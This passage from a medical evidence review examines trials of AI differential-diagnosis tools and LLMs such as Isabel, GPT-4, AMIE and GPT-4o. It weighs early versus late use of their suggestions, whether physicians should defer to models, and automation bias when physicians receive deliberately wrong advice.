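The best evidence against showing suggestions early comes from Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. In 2020 they recruited 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practicing physicians at six Canadian medical schools. Each participant worked through 16 written cases using the diagnostic software Isabel. The cases were the eight easiest and eight hardest of the 36 that Friedman and colleagues had used.

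All 190 participants first wrote a differential from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel and revised the list, and revised it again after reading the rest of the case. The late group read the rest of the case before using Isabel.

| Differentials that included the right diagnosis | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| First list, from the main complaint | 12% | 11% |
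| Second list | 19%, after Isabel | 21%, after the full case |
| Final list | 25%, after the full case | 30%, after Isabel |

Unlike Kostopoulou and colleagues, Sibbald and colleagues compared early and late use directly. The late group's final lists included the right diagnosis more often, by five percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 8). Their lists were also shorter, with 6.2 diagnoses on average against 7.1, so length does not explain the difference.

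The same numbers give a rough idea of how much early use of Isabel helped. The late group made its second list with the full case and no software, and that list contained the right diagnosis 21% of the time, compared with 25% for the early group's final list. The figures were 13% and 24% among students, and 25% for both lists among practicing physicians. The subgroups are small and the researchers did not test these differences formally, but the differences suggest that most of the benefit of an early list went to students. That would make sense if experienced physicians already think of most of the diagnoses that Isabel can suggest from a main complaint.

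The two trials may disagree because they set different tasks. The GPs could choose what to ask, whereas the Canadian participants received a complete written case, so an early list could help the Canadians interpret findings but not discover any. The GPs also had to name one most likely diagnosis, so late advice helped only if they abandoned the answer they had just submitted. The Canadians could add a diagnosis to their list and keep the others. Their willingness to add a late suggestion does not show that they would act on it.

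Isabel also received more information when participants used it late, because they could enter findings from the full case. The late group spent longer, 189 seconds per case compared with 89 for the early group, and had two opportunities to think about the complete case instead of one. The trial had no group that revised its differential without software, so some of the late group's gain may come simply from reconsidering the case.

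In the trial's ISRCTN registration, *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, the researchers predicted that early use would bring the largest improvements. In the published paper, they say they expected late use to improve accuracy and early use to have little effect on it. The discrepancy doesn't change the data, but the advantage for late use looks less like a successful prediction than the paper implies.

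Everyone in both groups wrote a differential first, so comparing the groups provides no evidence against doing so. The early group's procedure is a possible compromise. They wrote their first thoughts from the main complaint, looked at suggestions, and then read the findings with both lists in mind. A GP could do the same before questioning a patient. Comparing this with showing suggestions before the GP has written anything would require another trial.

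### Whether a language model could supply the list

The lists in the GP studies took human work. Two GPs checked DXplain's suggestions for the trial of 297 GPs, and the lists for the prototype combined the output of DXplain and Isabel with suggestions from academic GPs. An LLM could write a list for any complaint in seconds. But early in a consultation it would have very little information, and how well LLMs perform with so little is disputed.

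In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. The models received each case in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. They did worst on the differential, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. But Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The researchers concluded that LLMs settle on single answers too early.

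Models had to select all the answers that applied, and the 80% failure rate counts every response that missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. A model failed if it listed four of five correct diagnoses, or if it listed all five and added an incorrect sixth, which would be a minor fault in a list of reminders. The failure rate therefore can't show whether models considered too few diagnoses or too many, and it does not mean that the right disease was missing from 80% of the lists. The adjusted gap was much smaller on the study's other measure, average accuracy, where models scored about 21 percentage points lower on questions about the differential than on those about the final diagnosis.

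The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and did not compare the models with clinicians. The results are a reason to check LLM lists before giving them to GPs, but they do not show that the lists would be worse than the GPs' own first ideas.

A different test gave a much more favorable result. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge differentials for 76 emergency department cases without knowing who or what had written each differential. At initial triage, a model gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians. The model's advantage was greatest at this stage, when the least information was available. Writing a differential at triage is closer to suggesting diagnoses early in a real case than selecting every correct option in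 a teaching question is. But the study does not show that physicians make better diagnoses after reading the model's differential.

### A list of reminders or a single answer

An LLM can be much more useful for reminding a physician of possible diagnoses than for giving a single answer. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives results for GPT-4, now an old model, on 392 published cases. GPT-4's list of ten diagnoses included the right one in 340 cases (86.7%), but its first choice was right in only 214 (54.6%). A physician who read only the first choice would not have seen the right diagnosis in the 126 cases where it was lower on the list. A newer model shows some sign of the same pattern. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* reports that GPT-5.1, given records of patients with acute poisoning,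 tended to include the right diagnosis in the differential instead of naming it as the main one.

But the physician still has to recognize the right diagnosis among the wrong ones. The GPs with early support had the correct one on every list and still misdiagnosed 31% of their cases. Sibbald and colleagues note that even experienced clinicians may pass over a correct suggestion if they do not know the disease or do not see its relevance. In the first of the three online experiments, some physicians also called the lists of 18 or 23 diagnoses lengthy, distracting and confusing.

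A single suggestion is easier to read but may lead clinicians to consider fewer diagnoses. Staal, Speelman and colleagues, in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, gave medical interns six cases, each with a GP's referral letter that suggested the right diagnosis, a wrong one or none. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government digest of patient-safety research, the suggestions did not affect the interns' accuracy but reduced the number of diagnoses they considered. In the Isabel trial, by contrast, early suggestions raised the average number of diagnoses considered from 5.6 to 8.0.

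The order of a list also matters. Kostopoulou and colleagues randomized the order of theirs because GPs might ignore diagnoses near the bottom. If an LLM's list is ranked and includes an argument for the first diagnosis, the physician may stop there, so the list can work like a single answer. The AI-first physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues saw five ranked diagnoses for a case whose findings were already written out. Their results are therefore weak evidence about an unranked list shown before the physician's first question.

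## The case for relying more on the model

Early lists and written first answers are meant to help physicians reach their own diagnosis. In several studies, however, a model working alone scored higher than physicians who had access to the same model. If that is typical, ignoring the model's good suggestions may harm patients more than following its bad ones, and a rule that makes physicians rely more on their own diagnoses could do harm.

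### What ignored advice costs

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the model was right, and switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in only 17. They therefore missed more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice.

That comparison alone does not show that the physicians should have deferred, because always taking the model's answer would have gained them the 61 cases but lost them 31 in which they rightly kept their own answer. Overall, deferring would still have produced more right answers, 644 of 736 (88%), against 608 (83%) for the physicians who saw the advice and decided for themselves.

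Always deferring to the model beats deciding case by case when the helpful switches physicians fail to make outnumber the harmful ones they avoid. If physicians make a share *h* of the *H* possible helpful switches and a share *m* of the *M* possible harmful ones, this means (1 − *h*) × *H* is greater than (1 − *m*) × *M*. In the dermatology study, the two sides are 61 and 31. With the invented model B in the AI-first workflow, they are 3 and 12, so always deferring would get nine fewer cases right than deciding case by case. The argument for relying more on the model therefore holds only if the model is clearly better than the physician, or if physicians are poor at telling its good advice from its bad.

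### GPT-4 against the physicians who were using it

The best-known result of this kind comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians, about half still in training, to work either with only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or with GPT-4 as well. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases. Physicians in the GPT-4 group could consult it whenever they liked, so the trial tested neither the clinician-first nor the AI-first workflow.

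The physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Sánchez points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

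The researchers generated the AI-alone answers with a prompt that contained no worked examples, which they refined over several drafts and entered with each case's text and questions. They ran every case three times in separate sessions and gave the unaltered answers to the graders mixed with the physicians' answers, without revealing which were which. The 92% is therefore based on 18 answers to six cases, which helps explain the wide interval.

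The physicians received no such prompt and no training. Of the 25 who had GPT-4, 16 had previously used it less than once a month, if at all. All the surviving chat logs show that they tried it, but some may have asked only one narrow question and never seen a full differential. A physician might also have accepted GPT-4's diagnosis but left out the reasoning that earned most of the marks. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared when physicians used it. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that physicians ignored the model's advice than the dermatology study, in which the researchers could see each physician's answer before and after the model's.

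The gap prompted Everett and colleagues to build their customized GPT-4 and run their own trial, they explain in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*. Physicians did better with GPT-4 on another kind of task than they had in the diagnosis trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial at the same three medical centers, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources.

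### Why 92% is not a rate of correct diagnoses

Goh and colleagues wanted to assess physicians' reasoning as well as their final answers, so they had them fill in a grid based on deliberate reflection. For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

| Part of the answer | Points |
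|---|---|
| Each plausible diagnosis | 1 |
| Findings in favor of each diagnosis | 0 to 2 |
| Findings against each diagnosis | 0 to 2 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one |
| Next steps | 0 to 2 |

If the next steps are marked together out of 2, the total is 19, and the final diagnosis contributes about a tenth of it. A physician who settles on the second-best diagnosis but does everything else perfectly scores 18 out of 19 (95%), while one who names the right disease but earns only half the marks for findings and next steps scores 12 (63%).

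The rubric also rewards complete answers. A model can easily fill in every box, whereas the physicians spent about nine minutes on a typical case and had more cases to complete. Part of the 16-point gap may reflect how much each wrote down, but the published scores don't show how large that part is.

The results for the final diagnosis alone favored assisted physicians more than the rubric scores did. Their odds of giving an answer that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times those of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). The interval includes no effect, but also a benefit as large as a fourfold increase in the odds.

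### AMIE and the hardest published cases

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) scored the differentials directly. They tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM that Google adapted for diagnosis, on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). These are real but very difficult cases that the journal presents as puzzles for an expert to solve. The results first appeared in a 2023 preprint, and this version of AMIE used Google's PaLM 2, so the model is about as old as the GPT-4 that Goh and colleagues tested.

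Twenty American internists worked in pairs matched for experience, and both members of a pair read the same cases. For each case, each internist first wrote three to ten diagnoses without help. One member of the pair then revised their list using web searches and reference works. The other could also use AMIE.

| Differential | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis anywhere in the top ten |
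|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unaided (both groups) | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians, after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians, after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE did better than the physicians even though it received only the main text of each report, while they could also see the images and tables. AMIE's longer lists don't explain the result. When McDuff and colleagues cut its list in each case to the number of diagnoses the physician had given, the list still included the right one 59.4% of the time.

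Physicians benefited from AMIE. They added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, whereas physicians who only searched the web added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. But AMIE mostly made the lists longer and more complete, with the median rising from six diagnoses to eight. AMIE users' top-ranked diagnoses were hardly more accurate than those of physicians who had searched the web, so a physician who treats only the top-ranked diagnosis would have gained little from the extra entries.

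The assisted physicians also scored seven points lower than AMIE alone, so some of them probably saw the right diagnosis and left it out. McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the physicians afterwards and concluded that the physicians tended to anchor on their unaided lists. They add that having to write those lists first may have worsened the anchoring, which is a direct criticism of the clinician-first workflow.

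However, every physician in the study wrote a list first, so there was no group to compare them with. Some physicians may also have worked from worse suggestions than AMIE produced on its own, rather than ignoring the right diagnosis. In interviews, several said that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the case did not support.

Later models are considerably better at this kind of case. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview included the right diagnosis in 78% of 143 NEJM cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases previously used to test GPT-4, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), Dr. CaBot used only referral notes and found the working diagnosis for 50 of 72 patients whom earlier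 doctors had been unable to diagnose. As models become more accurate, switching to their diagnosis would help more often and harm less often. If physicians kept accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates, they would fall further behind the model each year.

### Systems that interview the patient

A written case leaves out the work of getting the facts from the patient. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had AMIE and 20 primary care physicians interview actors playing patients by text chat in 159 scenarios. Specialists judged AMIE's differentials more accurate than the physicians', whether they counted only the first diagnosis or all ten.

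AMIE could have outperformed the physicians by asking better questions or by making better use of the answers. To find out which, Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' interviews. It diagnosed about as well from these as from its own interviews, and better than the physicians had. This suggests that the physicians had gathered the necessary information but made less use of it than AMIE did. The comparison used an automated scorer. The physicians were also not used to typing to patients, which may have hurt their thinking as well as their bedside manner.

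Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025) went further and made the physician a reviewer. A version of AMIE using Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed actors in 60 scenarios without telling them a diagnosis. It then wrote a clinical note with a differential and a plan. An experienced primary care physician edited the note and decided whether to send the advice. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions.

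AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. When experienced physicians reviewed AMIE's diagnoses, their edits improved only 4 of the 60 and made 13 worse. The same kind of review improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios, so the reviewers could evidently correct weaker work.

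This experiment is better evidence for deferring than the trial by Goh and colleagues, because it shows what physicians did with diagnoses they had read. But it was small and used actors. Reviewers frequently shortened AMIE's wordy notes, sometimes by deleting the justification for its differential, and graders may have marked the notes down for that even when the reviewer agreed with the diagnosis. The other clinicians were also working in an unusual way, because they were not allowed to give advice during the interview, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

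### A hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. AMIE by then used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before their appointments, while a physician watched for danger. The patients' clinicians received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before the visit.

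Three physicians later reviewed the records of the 98 patients who completed both steps and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's differential had included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). Other physicians graded the differentials without being told who had written them, and detected no difference in quality between AMIE's and the clinicians'. Graders found the clinicians' management plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

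AMIE's large advantage over physicians when the patients were actors is missing here. The clinicians had much more information, since they could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues also shortened AMIE's lists to match the clinicians' before the graders saw them. AMIE might therefore outperform the clinicians on equal terms, but it hardly matters to the patient whether clinicians do well because they reason well or because they could do a physical exam.

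The 90% may also be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reviewers relied on a clinician's judgment, often that of the clinician who had received AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the diagnosis that clinician recorded, AMIE's answer was partly checked against itself. In the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

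Every patient in the study talked to AMIE first, and every clinician was meant to receive its list. The study therefore had no comparison group and cannot show whether the list improved the clinicians' diagnoses. Clinicians thought AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of the 44 visits for which they had read its material and completed a survey.

### Pooled evidence on people working with AI

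Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. According to MIT Sloan, where the three work, combinations were most likely to succeed in tasks where people outperform the AI.

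A team that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the person alone, as happened with the invented model A. With the weaker model B, clinicians who wrote first did better than either they or the model did alone. Both examples match the pattern in the meta-analysis, in which a person with good judgment improves on a weak model's results but mostly adds errors to a strong one's.

Healthcare studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a pooled analysis of 52 of them by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other in sequence. That seems to count against writing a diagnosis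 first, although "sequential hand-off" may also describe arrangements in which the AI goes first.

A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covers 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI. The studies usually measured performance on a short task and seldom followed what happened to patients.

People may also need time to learn when to trust a particular system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments like those in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues hinder this learning. A physician who never finds out which of the model's suggestions were right cannot get better at choosing among them. If the paper is right, the pooled results describe beginners, and experienced users might close some of the gap.

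### From a higher score to a rule of deferring

The researchers do not recommend that physicians defer to the model. Goh and colleagues write that their results do not support using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. Concluding that physicians should defer to the model because it scored higher requires several assumptions, some more plausible than others.

Hard cases give a model many chances to correct physicians, because physicians often get them wrong. Goh and colleagues excluded simple cases with few plausible diagnoses, and the NEJM cases are harder still. If physicians are right in 97 of 100 routine cases, a model can correct at most three, while any error it makes on the other 97 could lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. Supporters of the model can reply that hard cases are a fair test because physicians mostly need advice on those. That is a good reason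 to consult a model when a case is puzzling, but it doesn't justify accepting the model's answer in every routine case. The Boston patients are the closest available approximation to routine practice, and AMIE's differentials for them were no better than the clinicians'.

Written cases also contain information that someone has already selected. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could write such a concise and complete report at the start of a consultation. For the woman with chest pain, a case writer who mentions her swollen calf has already done much of the diagnostic work. This objection applies less to AMIE, which reached good differentials from interviews it conducted itself. But a chat program cannot look at a patient's leg, and the version that Vedadi and colleagues tested covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important. The human groups covered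 even fewer (40% and 52%), but a reviewer who trusts AMIE's note will still miss whatever it failed to ask about.

The weakest objection is that a model might simply remember a published case, though the worry is serious for the NEJM reports, which anyone training a model could have collected. McDuff and colleagues checked by separating the cases whose text overlapped with PaLM 2's training data from the 56 that did not. In those 56, AMIE listed the right diagnosis slightly less often than in the full set (55% against 59%) but ranked it first more often (35% against 29%), so memory does not seem to account for its performance. The cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues have never appeared in public, and the Boston patients fell ill after the model's training data ended.

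Inexperience probably explains some of the physicians' poor performance. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 more than monthly scored 5 points higher with it than without it, while less frequent users scored half a point lower. Both intervals were wide and included zero, so the difference may be due to chance. If practice helps, hospitals should train physicians or give them a well-designed prompt before asking them to give up their own judgment. But Vedadi and colleagues gave experienced reviewers a purpose-built screen, designed with other physicians, and the reviewers still made AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better.

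Legal responsibility alone does not decide how much weight a physician should give to advice. Vedadi and colleagues stress that diagnosis is a regulated activity and that a licensed professional has to answer for it. But a physician who overrules a better diagnostician out of a sense of duty does not serve the patient. Physicians already answer for treatments that they base on a radiologist's report, and nobody thinks they should reread every scan.

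But a physician who always agrees with the model does not protect against its errors. To catch them, the physician needs some way to tell when the model is wrong. AMIE's confidence did not help with this in Boston, because it rose as each conversation went on, whether or not the final differential contained the right diagnosis. The physician would have to use something AMIE lacked, such as the examination, the medical record or knowledge of the patient.

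A physician can rely more on a model by testing for the diagnoses it suggests, without accepting its conclusion. If it ranks pulmonary embolism first and the GP thinks the woman has an infection, the GP can test for a clot without deciding which of them is the better diagnostician. This keeps much of the benefit of a good suggestion and limits the damage from a bad one, but it could require many extra tests, because a list of ten diagnoses often contains something alarming. The graders in Boston already considered AMIE's plans less cost-effective than the clinicians' own.

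## How often physicians follow a wrong suggestion

How much a clinician-first rule could help depends on how much damage wrong suggestions do. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving physicians wrong advice.

### Errors inserted into GPT-4o's advice

The most direct test with an LLM is a randomized trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, fewer than the 50 planned in its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

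Half the physicians had access to GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half had access to versions in which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, using a rubric that closely resembled Goh and colleagues'. A separate score covered only the final diagnosis, with half marks for a reasonable second-best answer.

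| Average over all six cases | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

An adjusted gap estimates what the difference would have been if the two groups had been alike in other respects that affect the score. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily be stronger by chance. Suppose senior physicians score 8 points higher than junior ones, and the share of seniors was 30 percentage points higher in the group with flawed advice. With equally good advice, that group should have scored 2.4 points higher than the other (0.3 × 8). It scored 11.6 points lower, so the errors would have lowered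 its score by 14.0 points. The seniority figures are invented, but an imbalance in this direction would explain why adjustment widened the gap.

### The three cases with errors

The averages understate how much flawed advice lowered scores, because both groups had good advice in three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three is twice the average gap, or about 29 points for the final diagnosis (37 after adjustment). If the six cases were also equally difficult, physicians scored about 90% with good advice and about 62% with flawed advice.

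These scores are very close to the percentage of correct diagnoses, because the graders must have given almost no half marks. If every score had been 0 or 100, an average of 76.1 would imply a standard deviation of 42.6, and the published figure is 42.5.

Doubling the gap may overstate the loss from the flawed advice, because a physician who spotted one error might have started to distrust the good recommendations in the other three cases too. But the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If they consulted it for every case and the rest never saw it, the 29-point drop across all participants becomes about 41 points among those who read the flawed advice.

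None of these figures is the share of physicians who followed a wrong suggestion. The researchers scored final answers, and a physician can get a flawed case wrong without copying the error. More importantly, nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the gap between good and bad advice combines physicians who abandoned a diagnosis they would have got right alone with physicians who would have been wrong alone and missed the correction that good advice would have given them. If physicians were right in 70 of 100 cases alone, 90 with good advice and 62 with bad advice, the gap would be 28 cases, but bad advice would have caused only 8 more errors than no advice. The result does show that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. The same group later tested warning signals with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral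 Nudges*.

### Bad advice compared with no advice

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an older American experiment that did measure how clinicians performed without AI. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was the cause. The AI was a model that predicted how likely each disease was, not an LLM. Participants did two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with it.

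Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below the baseline when they saw predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased, and adding explanations to those predictions did not prevent this drop. The accuracy figures count judgments about each disease separately, so an 11-point fall does not mean that 11% more patients received a wrong diagnosis.

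The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation with 223 health professionals, which also found that wrong AI advice made them less accurate than having no AI. Right advice reportedly made a correct decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

The largest effect comes from mammography. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

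| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Like the trial in Pakistan, this study is limited because it compared right advice with wrong advice. The radiologists were also choosing a category on a scale, where a neighboring one may look nearly as reasonable as the right answer. A GP who reads "chest infection" in a model's answer, by contrast, can check it against findings that fit a blood clot much better.

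### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Wrong advice would do less harm over time if physicians noticed that it kept being wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments on whether they do. The experiments involved treatment decisions rather than diagnoses, and did not use an LLM.

The participants, who said they were working physicians, treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An "AI" had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

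In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for everyone. Of the patients who took it, 70% recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't, so the correct rating was 50, the difference between these rates. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
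|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed what the physicians did, and this made the labels look right. In the first experiment, the treatment rates in the table imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered and 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients under one label with treated patients under the other. In the second experiment, to see that the drug was useless, the physician also had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and there were on average only six or seven untreated "highly sensitive" patients.

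The same thing could happen with diagnoses. If a model keeps ranking chest infection first, the GP orders fewer scans for clots and finds fewer clots, which makes the model look reliable. Feedback may therefore be less useful than it seems for teaching physicians when to trust a model, because their decisions determine which feedback they get.

However, the task was very unlike clinical work. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, so they had no symptoms or test results to check it against, and it was reasonable to follow it at first. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell them whether the AI had been validated. The physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability and their attitudes to AI in general, which only the first experiment measured, had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the labels.

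### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers plant errors because a good model makes too few of its own to study. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a set of six cases will contain no errors about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Researchers can instead use cases in which the software actually failed. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a Japanese study from 2021, tested 22 physicians on 16 cases. The program, which was not an LLM, listed ten diagnoses for each case, and in eight cases the list lacked the right one.

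Planted errors probably do more harm per error than natural ones, because natural errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where the physician may be wrong anyway. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case that nearly everyone would otherwise get right. The researcher can also choose an error that is plausible and serious, whereas many of a model's own mistakes are obvious or harmless. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians lost about 18 correct diagnoses per 100 of the model's own errors (17 of 92). The trial in Pakistan, which used planted errors, suggests a loss of about 29 per 100. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Pakistan figure also includes missed help from the model, and the physicians in the dermatology study had all made a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

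In other ways, planted errors may be easier to catch. An edited recommendation may contradict itself, for example by naming a chest infection but still listing findings that point to a clot. When an LLM makes the mistake itself, it often writes fluent reasons that all support the wrong diagnosis. Planted errors are also frequent. A physician who meets three in six cases has reason to become suspicious, while one whose model has been right for two weeks may trust it enough to stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues tried to create that trust with their ten correct suggestions, but this may not have been necessary. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reviews an earlier experiment on suggested diagnoses, in which physicians were no more or less likely to accept later suggestions when the correct ones came first.

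There is less evidence on the errors that LLMs make on their own. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM differentials helped less experienced physicians diagnose more accurately but did not help specialists, and biased responses markedly reduced the improvement. The radiology experiment in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* also left GPT-4's own errors in the advice to imitate routine use.

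Physicians accept errors that older software makes in routine practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. This study is probably the best guide to how people treat a familiar tool that is usually right, though a heart tracing gives a physician far less information for questioning the software than a patient's whole history does.

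*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who received the chatbot's assessments with the notes of those who did not. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. This is reassuring, because wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to distinguish. But the trial did not test wrong advice, and a physician who adopts one bad diagnosis in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

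### Why these trials do not test the order of work

Qazi and colleagues gave both groups access to GPT-4o's advice in the same way and varied only its content. Vinas and colleagues always showed physicians the label before they made a decision. They consider this the most common arrangement in practice, and mention asking physicians for a first opinion as an alternative they did not test. To test whether writing first helps, researchers have to give physicians the same wrong suggestion at different points in their work.

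The harm from bad advice limits what writing a diagnosis first could achieve. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a wrong suggestion lowers the physician's chance of a right diagnosis by 30 points compared with a right suggestion. The model's errors then lead to three fewer right diagnoses per 100 cases. Writing first cannot recover all three, because it does not supply the correct answer that the model failed to give. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, about 11 of every 16 points lost were real harm, meaning a drop below physicians' accuracy without the model. If the same share applies here, writing first would save about two diagnoses per 100 cases if it worked perfectly. With a model that is wrong half the time, it would save about ten.

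## Whether writing first protects against wrong suggestions

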